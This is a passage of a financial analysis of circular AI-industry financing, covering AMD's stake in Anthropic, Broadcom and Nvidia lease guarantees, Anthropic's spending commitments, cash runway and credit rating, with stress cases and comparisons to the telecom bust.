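| Broadcom and Anthropic | Yes, at present | None from the notes until Anthropic uses them, but they could cover 34% of the rent | Fairly strong for now |
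| AMD and Meta | Yes | Potentially very large, if AMD's shares reach $600 | Fairly strong for the first gigawatt, weak for the other five |
| Nvidia and OpenAI | Probably not | Large, because Nvidia's guarantee helps finance the Ohio site | Strong evidence that OpenAI wants computing, weak evidence that it can pay |

Meta can easily afford AMD's chips, but The Daily Upside notes that the warrant gives it an extraordinary incentive to keep buying them. If the shares Meta earns are worth nearly as much as the chips, its later orders will show little about what it would pay in cash. Anthropic has no comparable reason to order a second gigawatt, so such an order would be a clearer sign of demand.

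People clearly want OpenAI's product, but the company could not have bought nearly as much computing without money from investors and suppliers. More than a billion people were using ChatGPT every week by August 2026, according to Sacra. Cape Fear Advisors reports that OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion. Almost half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, which is also one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.

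TensorWave is a smaller company, but outsiders have even clearer reason to discount its order as evidence of demand. It aims to run 2 gigawatts of data centers, the same capacity as Anthropic's order, but investors valued the company at $1.55 billion. At $10 billion per gigawatt, the chips alone would cost about 13 times that. Whether TensorWave can buy them may well depend on AMD's money and reputation.

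The Broadcom order could become weaker evidence of demand even if the order itself didn't change. If Anthropic began paying much of its rent in 9% notes, outsiders should suspect that it was running short of cash or could no longer borrow more cheaply elsewhere.

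## Who loses if demand falls short

AMD sells chips to Anthropic and owns part of it, so one setback at Anthropic could hurt AMD in several ways. If businesses spent less on Claude, Anthropic might not order its second gigawatt of chips, and the value of AMD's stake would probably fall. If AMD had also guaranteed Anthropic's rent, it might have to pay that too. These losses are correlated, meaning they tend to happen together. That makes them more dangerous than the same sums at risk in unrelated companies, which would rarely all get into trouble in the same year.

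AMD would not necessarily lose on its chip sales and its stake in Anthropic at the same time. Anthropic could thrive and still replace AMD's chips with Google's, in which case a rise in the value of AMD's stake would partly make up for the lost order.

### A stress case for AMD

Suppose Anthropic installs the first gigawatt and cancels the second without a penalty. A gigawatt costs $10 billion, the lower of the earlier estimates, and AMD cannot sell the cancelled chips to anyone else. AMD's gross margin is 54%, the figure that 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026) gives for the third quarter of 2026. Suppose also that Anthropic's shares fall to 70% below what AMD paid. The shares AMD bought in November would then be worth $24.90 each, about 80% below their December 4 price.

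| | AMD has invested $2.5 billion | AMD has invested $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the shares | $1.75 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Lost gross profit on the second gigawatt | $5.4 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Total | $7.15 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Share loss compared with AMD's June cash of $13.1 billion | 13% | 27% |
| Total compared with AMD's June cash | 55% | 68% |

In both cases, AMD would lose more from the lost order than from its Anthropic shares, even if it had invested the full $5 billion and the shares became worthless. At the higher estimate of $16.7 billion per gigawatt, the lost gross profit would be $9.0 billion.

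The $5 billion column also makes the rather pessimistic assumption that AMD has invested the full amount before Anthropic cancels. If the milestones release money in proportion to the chips installed, AMD would have invested only $2.5 billion by then.

AMD could survive either case. It would already have paid for the shares, and the lost gross profit is money it would never receive, so neither loss would require it to pay anything more. It might, however, have to pay for parts for the cancelled chips. At a 54% margin, a gigawatt of chips costs AMD $4.6 billion to make, and it would lose that amount as well if it had bought all the parts and could not use them.

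The margin on AI racks may be lower than AMD's average. AMD expects revenue to rise from $13.4 billion in the third quarter to about $17 billion in the fourth, and its adjusted gross margin to slip from 56% to 55%. That implies a margin of about 51% on the additional revenue, but this is a rough estimate because the figures are rounded, and not all of the revenue comes from AI racks. The $3.5 billion loss on the shares would exceed the lost gross profit only if the margin on the racks were below 35%.

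The assumption that nobody else wants the chips matters more. If another customer bought them at full price, AMD would lose no gross profit, and the shares would be its largest loss. AMD said in November that demand exceeded supply, so it would probably find another buyer if Anthropic alone were in trouble.

In an industry-wide slump, AMD might lose orders from OpenAI and Meta as well. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each took one gigawatt less, AMD would lose $16.2 billion of gross profit, about nine times the loss on its first $2.5 billion of Anthropic shares. OpenAI and Meta would also earn fewer AMD shares under their warrants, so AMD's existing shareholders would be diluted less, which would offset a small part of their loss.

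AMD's growth depends on these orders. Quartr's *AMD (AMD) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports that AMD expected its data center revenue to more than double in 2027. A $10 billion order equals about a third of AMD's annual data center revenue at the pace of the second and third quarters of 2026.

### What a lease guarantee would add

A guarantee would change nothing in the stress case as long as Anthropic kept paying its rent, and a 70% fall in Anthropic's share price would not reduce its cash. If Anthropic stopped paying, the guarantee could easily become AMD's largest loss.

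AMD has not announced a guarantee for Anthropic, but Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI gives an idea of how large one could be. Nvidia capped it at $105 billion for 4.25 gigawatts, or $24.7 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, a guarantee for one gigawatt would be nearly twice the cash AMD held in June.

AMD would owe that much only if the building stayed empty for many years. If the landlord found a new tenant at 60% of the old rent, AMD would owe the other 40%, or $9.9 billion. Over 20 years, that is about $500 million a year, which AMD could pay at its current size. But the total would exceed both the lost gross profit on a $10 billion order and the most AMD could lose on its shares.

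AMD already faces some risk of this kind through its guarantees for unnamed partners and its own data center leases. If those partners also depend on demand for AI computing, they could run short of money at the same time as Anthropic.

### What Anthropic owes and when

Anthropic has far larger obligations than AMD. Its $900.9 billion of commitments run to 2045, so the total is a poor measure of its immediate risk. According to EconoTimes, $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030. The table is based on the assumption that this amount includes the $70.7 billion due in the first twelve months.

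| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

Some investors have misunderstood the schedule of Anthropic's spending commitments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) quotes Craig Manchuck, a bond manager at Osterweis Capital Management, who asks how to price a company that has committed to spend $900 billion over the next two years. The bill for the first year is less than a tenth of that. The following three years are a more serious problem, because the average yearly bill is about two-thirds higher than in the first year.

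Anthropic can't easily get out of most of these payments. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to $278.5 billion, and it can end those contracts early only if the supplier seriously breaches them. About $186.2 billion of all these payments, or 21%, comes from contracts that depend on conditions or that one side can end before performance.

Anthropic could save money soonest by ending its SpaceX contracts. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which should be in December 2026. Neither side can cancel one contract until January 2027 or the other until March 2027. With 90 days' notice, Anthropic could leave both by about the end of June and save $9.3 billion by the end of September.

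Anthropic could also move computers from research to serving paying customers. Serving customers cost it only $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Kahn. But this would not reduce the bill for capacity it has already committed to buy. Anthropic warned investors that it "must grow" its customer base and expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

### How long Anthropic's cash would last

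Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an unused credit line, and it raised about $117 billion more in November. The combined $263.6 billion is 3.7 times what it owes in the first twelve months.

How long the money lasts depends on revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, as Rijo reports, after a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Excluding that charge and computing costs, Anthropic's expenses were about $5.6 billion for the quarter, or $22.5 billion a year. The table below assumes these expenses stay at that level and Anthropic buys no computing beyond its existing commitments. It compares revenue staying at the October rate of $80 billion a year with revenue falling by half.

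| October 2026 to December 2030 | Revenue of $80 billion a year | Revenue of $40 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue minus other expenses | $244.4 billion | $74.4 billion |
| Payments due on commitments | $451.6 billion | $451.6 billion |
| Shortfall | $207.2 billion | $377.2 billion |
| Cash and credit after the offering | $263.6 billion | $263.6 billion |
| Left at the end of 2030 | $56.4 billion | –$113.6 billion |

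Anthropic could therefore stop growing and still pay its bills through 2030, but it would use most of its money. If its revenue halved immediately, it would run out of money in late 2029, assuming even payments after the first year. This estimate is pessimistic because Anthropic would presumably cut other costs and cancel what it could long before then. But the estimate also leaves out taxes, and the banks might withdraw the credit line.

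Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that the company plans around roughly the 10th percentile of its growth scenarios, which implies that it saw about a 10% chance of growing more slowly than planned. Outsiders cannot check the accuracy of those forecasts, and the commitments have grown a lot since then.

Suppliers and lenders owed money in 2029 or 2030 carry more risk than those paid in 2027. AMD is relatively well placed on the first gigawatt, which is due to start arriving in the first half of 2027, but more exposed on the second.

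### Anthropic's credit rating

Rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Ratings of BBB– and above count as investment grade, and anything lower is "junk," also called speculative or high-yield. Investment-grade companies can borrow more cheaply because many insurers and pension funds limit how much junk debt they hold.

Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), a smaller competitor of Moody's, S&P and Fitch, gave Anthropic a BB+ rating in June 2026, one notch below investment grade. According to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (2026), which cites documents obtained by the Financial Times, KBRA saw Anthropic's revenue and adjusted operating income but not its free cash flow. Its analysts had to rely on assumptions and used a risk score instead of a full financial model.

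The rating applied to about $4.4 billion of the $35 billion of debt behind the first leasing deal for Google's chips. Investors in that part depended on Anthropic's own credit and earned about 8.5%. Broadcom guaranteed the rest, which paid 5.75%. The gap of 2.75 percentage points roughly reflects how much safer lenders considered Broadcom, though it also compensates investors in the riskier part for being paid last.

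KBRA's rating predates the public offering, so it doesn't reflect the $117 billion Anthropic has since raised. But others expect a similar rating. The investment firm Blackstone reversed its earlier view in October and told investors that Anthropic could get a junk rating after going public, according to a Financial Times report relayed by EconoTimes' *FT: Blackstone Says Anthropic Could Get Below-Investment-Grade Rating* (2026). Managers of large bond funds told the Wall Street Journal in November that they expected a rating in the BB range, Radar Digital reports. None of the three main rating agencies had published a rating by November 23.

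Rao (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*, reports that bankers for both labs wanted them to get investment-grade ratings quickly. The banks would earn fees from arranging the debt, so their optimism is weak evidence of the labs' creditworthiness.

Anthropic has a lot of cash and, according to Wallstreetcn, had no debt on its own balance sheet in June (a figure that evidently leaves out Amazon's convertible notes). A junk rating can still make sense because a long lease, like a loan, commits the tenant to fixed payments whatever happens to its sales. Anthropic can clearly pay in 2027, but rating agencies also have to consider whether it could still pay in 2030.

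The rating could also affect AMD. If landlords doubt that Anthropic will pay its rent, they have more reason to ask a chipmaker for a guarantee, and that guarantee is riskier for the chipmaker.

### Checking the telecom warning signs

The five warning signs from the telecom bust look quite different at AMD, Nvidia and Broadcom. The table's first row compares each supplier's investments, promised loans and guarantees with its annual revenue. Lucent's loans and guarantees came to 28% on a similar measure.

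| Warning sign | AMD and Anthropic | Nvidia and OpenAI | Broadcom and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's money as a share of its sales | About 17%, including guarantees for other partners | About 46%, including other customers and partners | About 111%, before its support for the $63 billion leasing deal |
| Customer's other funding | Ample for this order | Large, but OpenAI needs help with the Ohio site | Ample now, though outside lenders rely on Broadcom |
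| Idle capacity | Little sign of it in 2026 | Little sign of it in 2026, but the guarantee starts in 2028 | Little sign of it in 2026, but deliveries begin in 2027 |
| Debt or equity | Equity | Equity and a guarantee of lease obligations | Mostly debt and guarantees |
| Disclosure | Share purchase clear, chip price and milestones secret | Size of the guarantee clear, some terms uncertain | Main terms known, but spread over several companies' filings |

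AMD's 17% is its $5 billion investment in Anthropic plus $4.1 billion of guarantees, divided by 2026 revenue of about $52 billion. The figure excludes the warrants, which lower the price of AMD's chips but cannot leave AMD with an unpaid loan.

Nvidia's 46% is the total of $118 billion in guarantees, nearly $50 billion already invested in AI labs and the $20 billion of further equity commitments that Cape Fear Advisors reports, divided by about $409 billion of revenue. The revenue figure assumes that the last quarter of Nvidia's fiscal year matches the third. Most of the guarantees have not taken effect yet, but Lucent's percentage also included credit its customers hadn't used.

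Broadcom's figure is the most worrying. Its offer of up to $42 billion in notes and its $29 billion guarantee total up to $71 billion, more than the roughly $64 billion of annual revenue implied by Cape Fear Advisors' earlier comparison with the lease. Its support for the $63 billion deal could add much more, because Broadcom has promised resale-value support equal to the deal's senior debt. That debt was $42 billion in an early plan, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026). But Broadcom would not lose all these sums at once, and its revenue should grow as it delivers the equipment.

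Broadcom's role in the deal is also harder to follow. Cape Fear Advisors found that Broadcom named Anthropic in its press release about the chip financing but called the company "a customer" in its regulatory filing on the guarantee. Outsiders had to combine documents from four companies to understand the deal.

Defenders of these deals point out that a company cannot default on equity. This is a good defense of AMD's investment, because AMD can lose its money but cannot demand repayment and push Anthropic into bankruptcy, as a lender could. Anthropic has also spent its shareholders' money slowly. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion.

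The defense is much weaker for Anthropic as a whole, because its leases and minimum commitments require fixed payments. It doesn't apply to Broadcom's notes.

Defenders also argue that suppliers are rich enough to absorb losses. Nvidia could owe at most $118 billion under its guarantees, or about seven months of its free cash flow at the rate of early 2026. AMD's share loss in the stress case is about three to five months of its free cash flow. This argument did not apply to Lucent, which was using up cash even during the boom. But a slump would also reduce the suppliers' cash flow, so these comparisons are most reassuring when only one customer is in trouble.

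### Warnings from officials and credit analysts

Officials worry more about losses spreading than about one chipmaker losing money. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that AI companies' shares looked especially expensive. The same month, the International Monetary Fund's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, compared the AI boom with the dot-com boom. He thought a bust was less likely to cause a financial crisis because most of the investment had not been funded with debt, so the losses would fall mainly on shareholders.

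In its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside investors and lenders, mostly as debt. The Bank warned that because AI companies have growing links with credit markets and with each other, a fall in share prices could also lead to losses on loans.

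The credit rating agency Moody's warned in September 2025 that Oracle's roughly $300 billion of new AI contracts made the company dependent on a few AI companies. Oracle would have to build expensive data centers before those customers paid for them.

Gourinchas's reassurance has become less convincing. By August 2026, the largest technology companies had borrowed more than $350 billion for AI, according to Stanciuc. The leasing deals for Anthropic's chips add to the debt that depends on AI customers' payments. Insurers and pension funds may hold some of this debt, so a failure could hurt people who never chose to invest in AI.

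AMD's purchase of Anthropic shares resembles what Gourinchas described in 2025, because AMD's shareholders would bear a loss. Nvidia's and Broadcom's guarantees are closer to what the Bank of England described, because lenders have relied on them in providing money. If several customers failed together, Nvidia and Broadcom might have to pay just when investors were doubting the two companies' own profits.

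### The fall in AI stocks in autumn 2026

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5, 2026, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters reported that investors worried about how companies would finance AI, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

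Anthropic raised money even when investors were nervous. It went public during what Radar Digital describes as the Nasdaq's worst week since 2020, and still sold its shares above the price range it had first proposed. The telecom carriers, by contrast, began to fail when investors stopped funding them.

But one very popular offering is weak evidence that other companies could raise money as easily. OpenAI, TensorWave or a small cloud company might have had a harder time that week.

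The fall did not show what happens when customers need less computing. AMD forecast fourth-quarter revenue growth of about 66% from a year earlier, and Nvidia's sales were still rising. Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by late October, before the worst of the fall. Nobody has yet had to resell a large number of AI chips after a major lab cancelled its order, or find a new tenant for a site as large as OpenAI's in Ohio.

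The fall is also weak evidence of how closely AMD's losses are linked. On December 4, AMD's stake in Anthropic gained value while AMD's own shares fell. Investors were probably distinguishing between AI companies that day, which they would have less reason to do if businesses stopped buying AI services.

### When chipmakers could no longer resell the chips

The suppliers' main defense is that they can send chips to someone else if a customer cancels. Nvidia's Colette Kress made this argument in August. It is convincing while other buyers are waiting for chips, because a cancellation then mostly changes who gets the next delivery.

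The circular financing would fail if several large customers cut their orders at once. This could happen quickly because the labs and cloud companies are each other's customers. If OpenAI and Anthropic needed less capacity, Microsoft and Oracle would have spare computers to rent out and less reason to buy AMD's racks. Meta might also have more capacity to rent out.

The defense would also weaken once supply caught up with demand, even if demand didn't slump. Nvidia expected the shortage to last through January 2028. AMD expects to finish its investment commitments by the end of fiscal 2028, so Anthropic's second gigawatt could well arrive after the shortage ends. Some of AMD's leases and the first phase of Nvidia's Ohio guarantee also start in 2028.

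If a customer cancelled an order, AMD might find it harder than Nvidia to sell the chips to someone else, because fewer companies have adapted their software to AMD's products. Claude and similar models are making software easier to adapt, but a buyer would still need a building with enough power and cooling for Helios racks.

AMD could lower its prices to find a buyer for the chips meant for Anthropic. At a 54% margin, it could sell a gigawatt of chips priced at $10 billion for as little as $4.6 billion and still cover the cost of making them. But its other customers would ask for the same discount, which could reduce AMD's profit on the chips it sells them.

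The price of short-term computing would be an early sign that the defense was failing. Anthropic was still paying a premium for it in the third quarter of 2026. If it became cheaper than long-term capacity, chipmakers could no longer count on another buyer paying full price.
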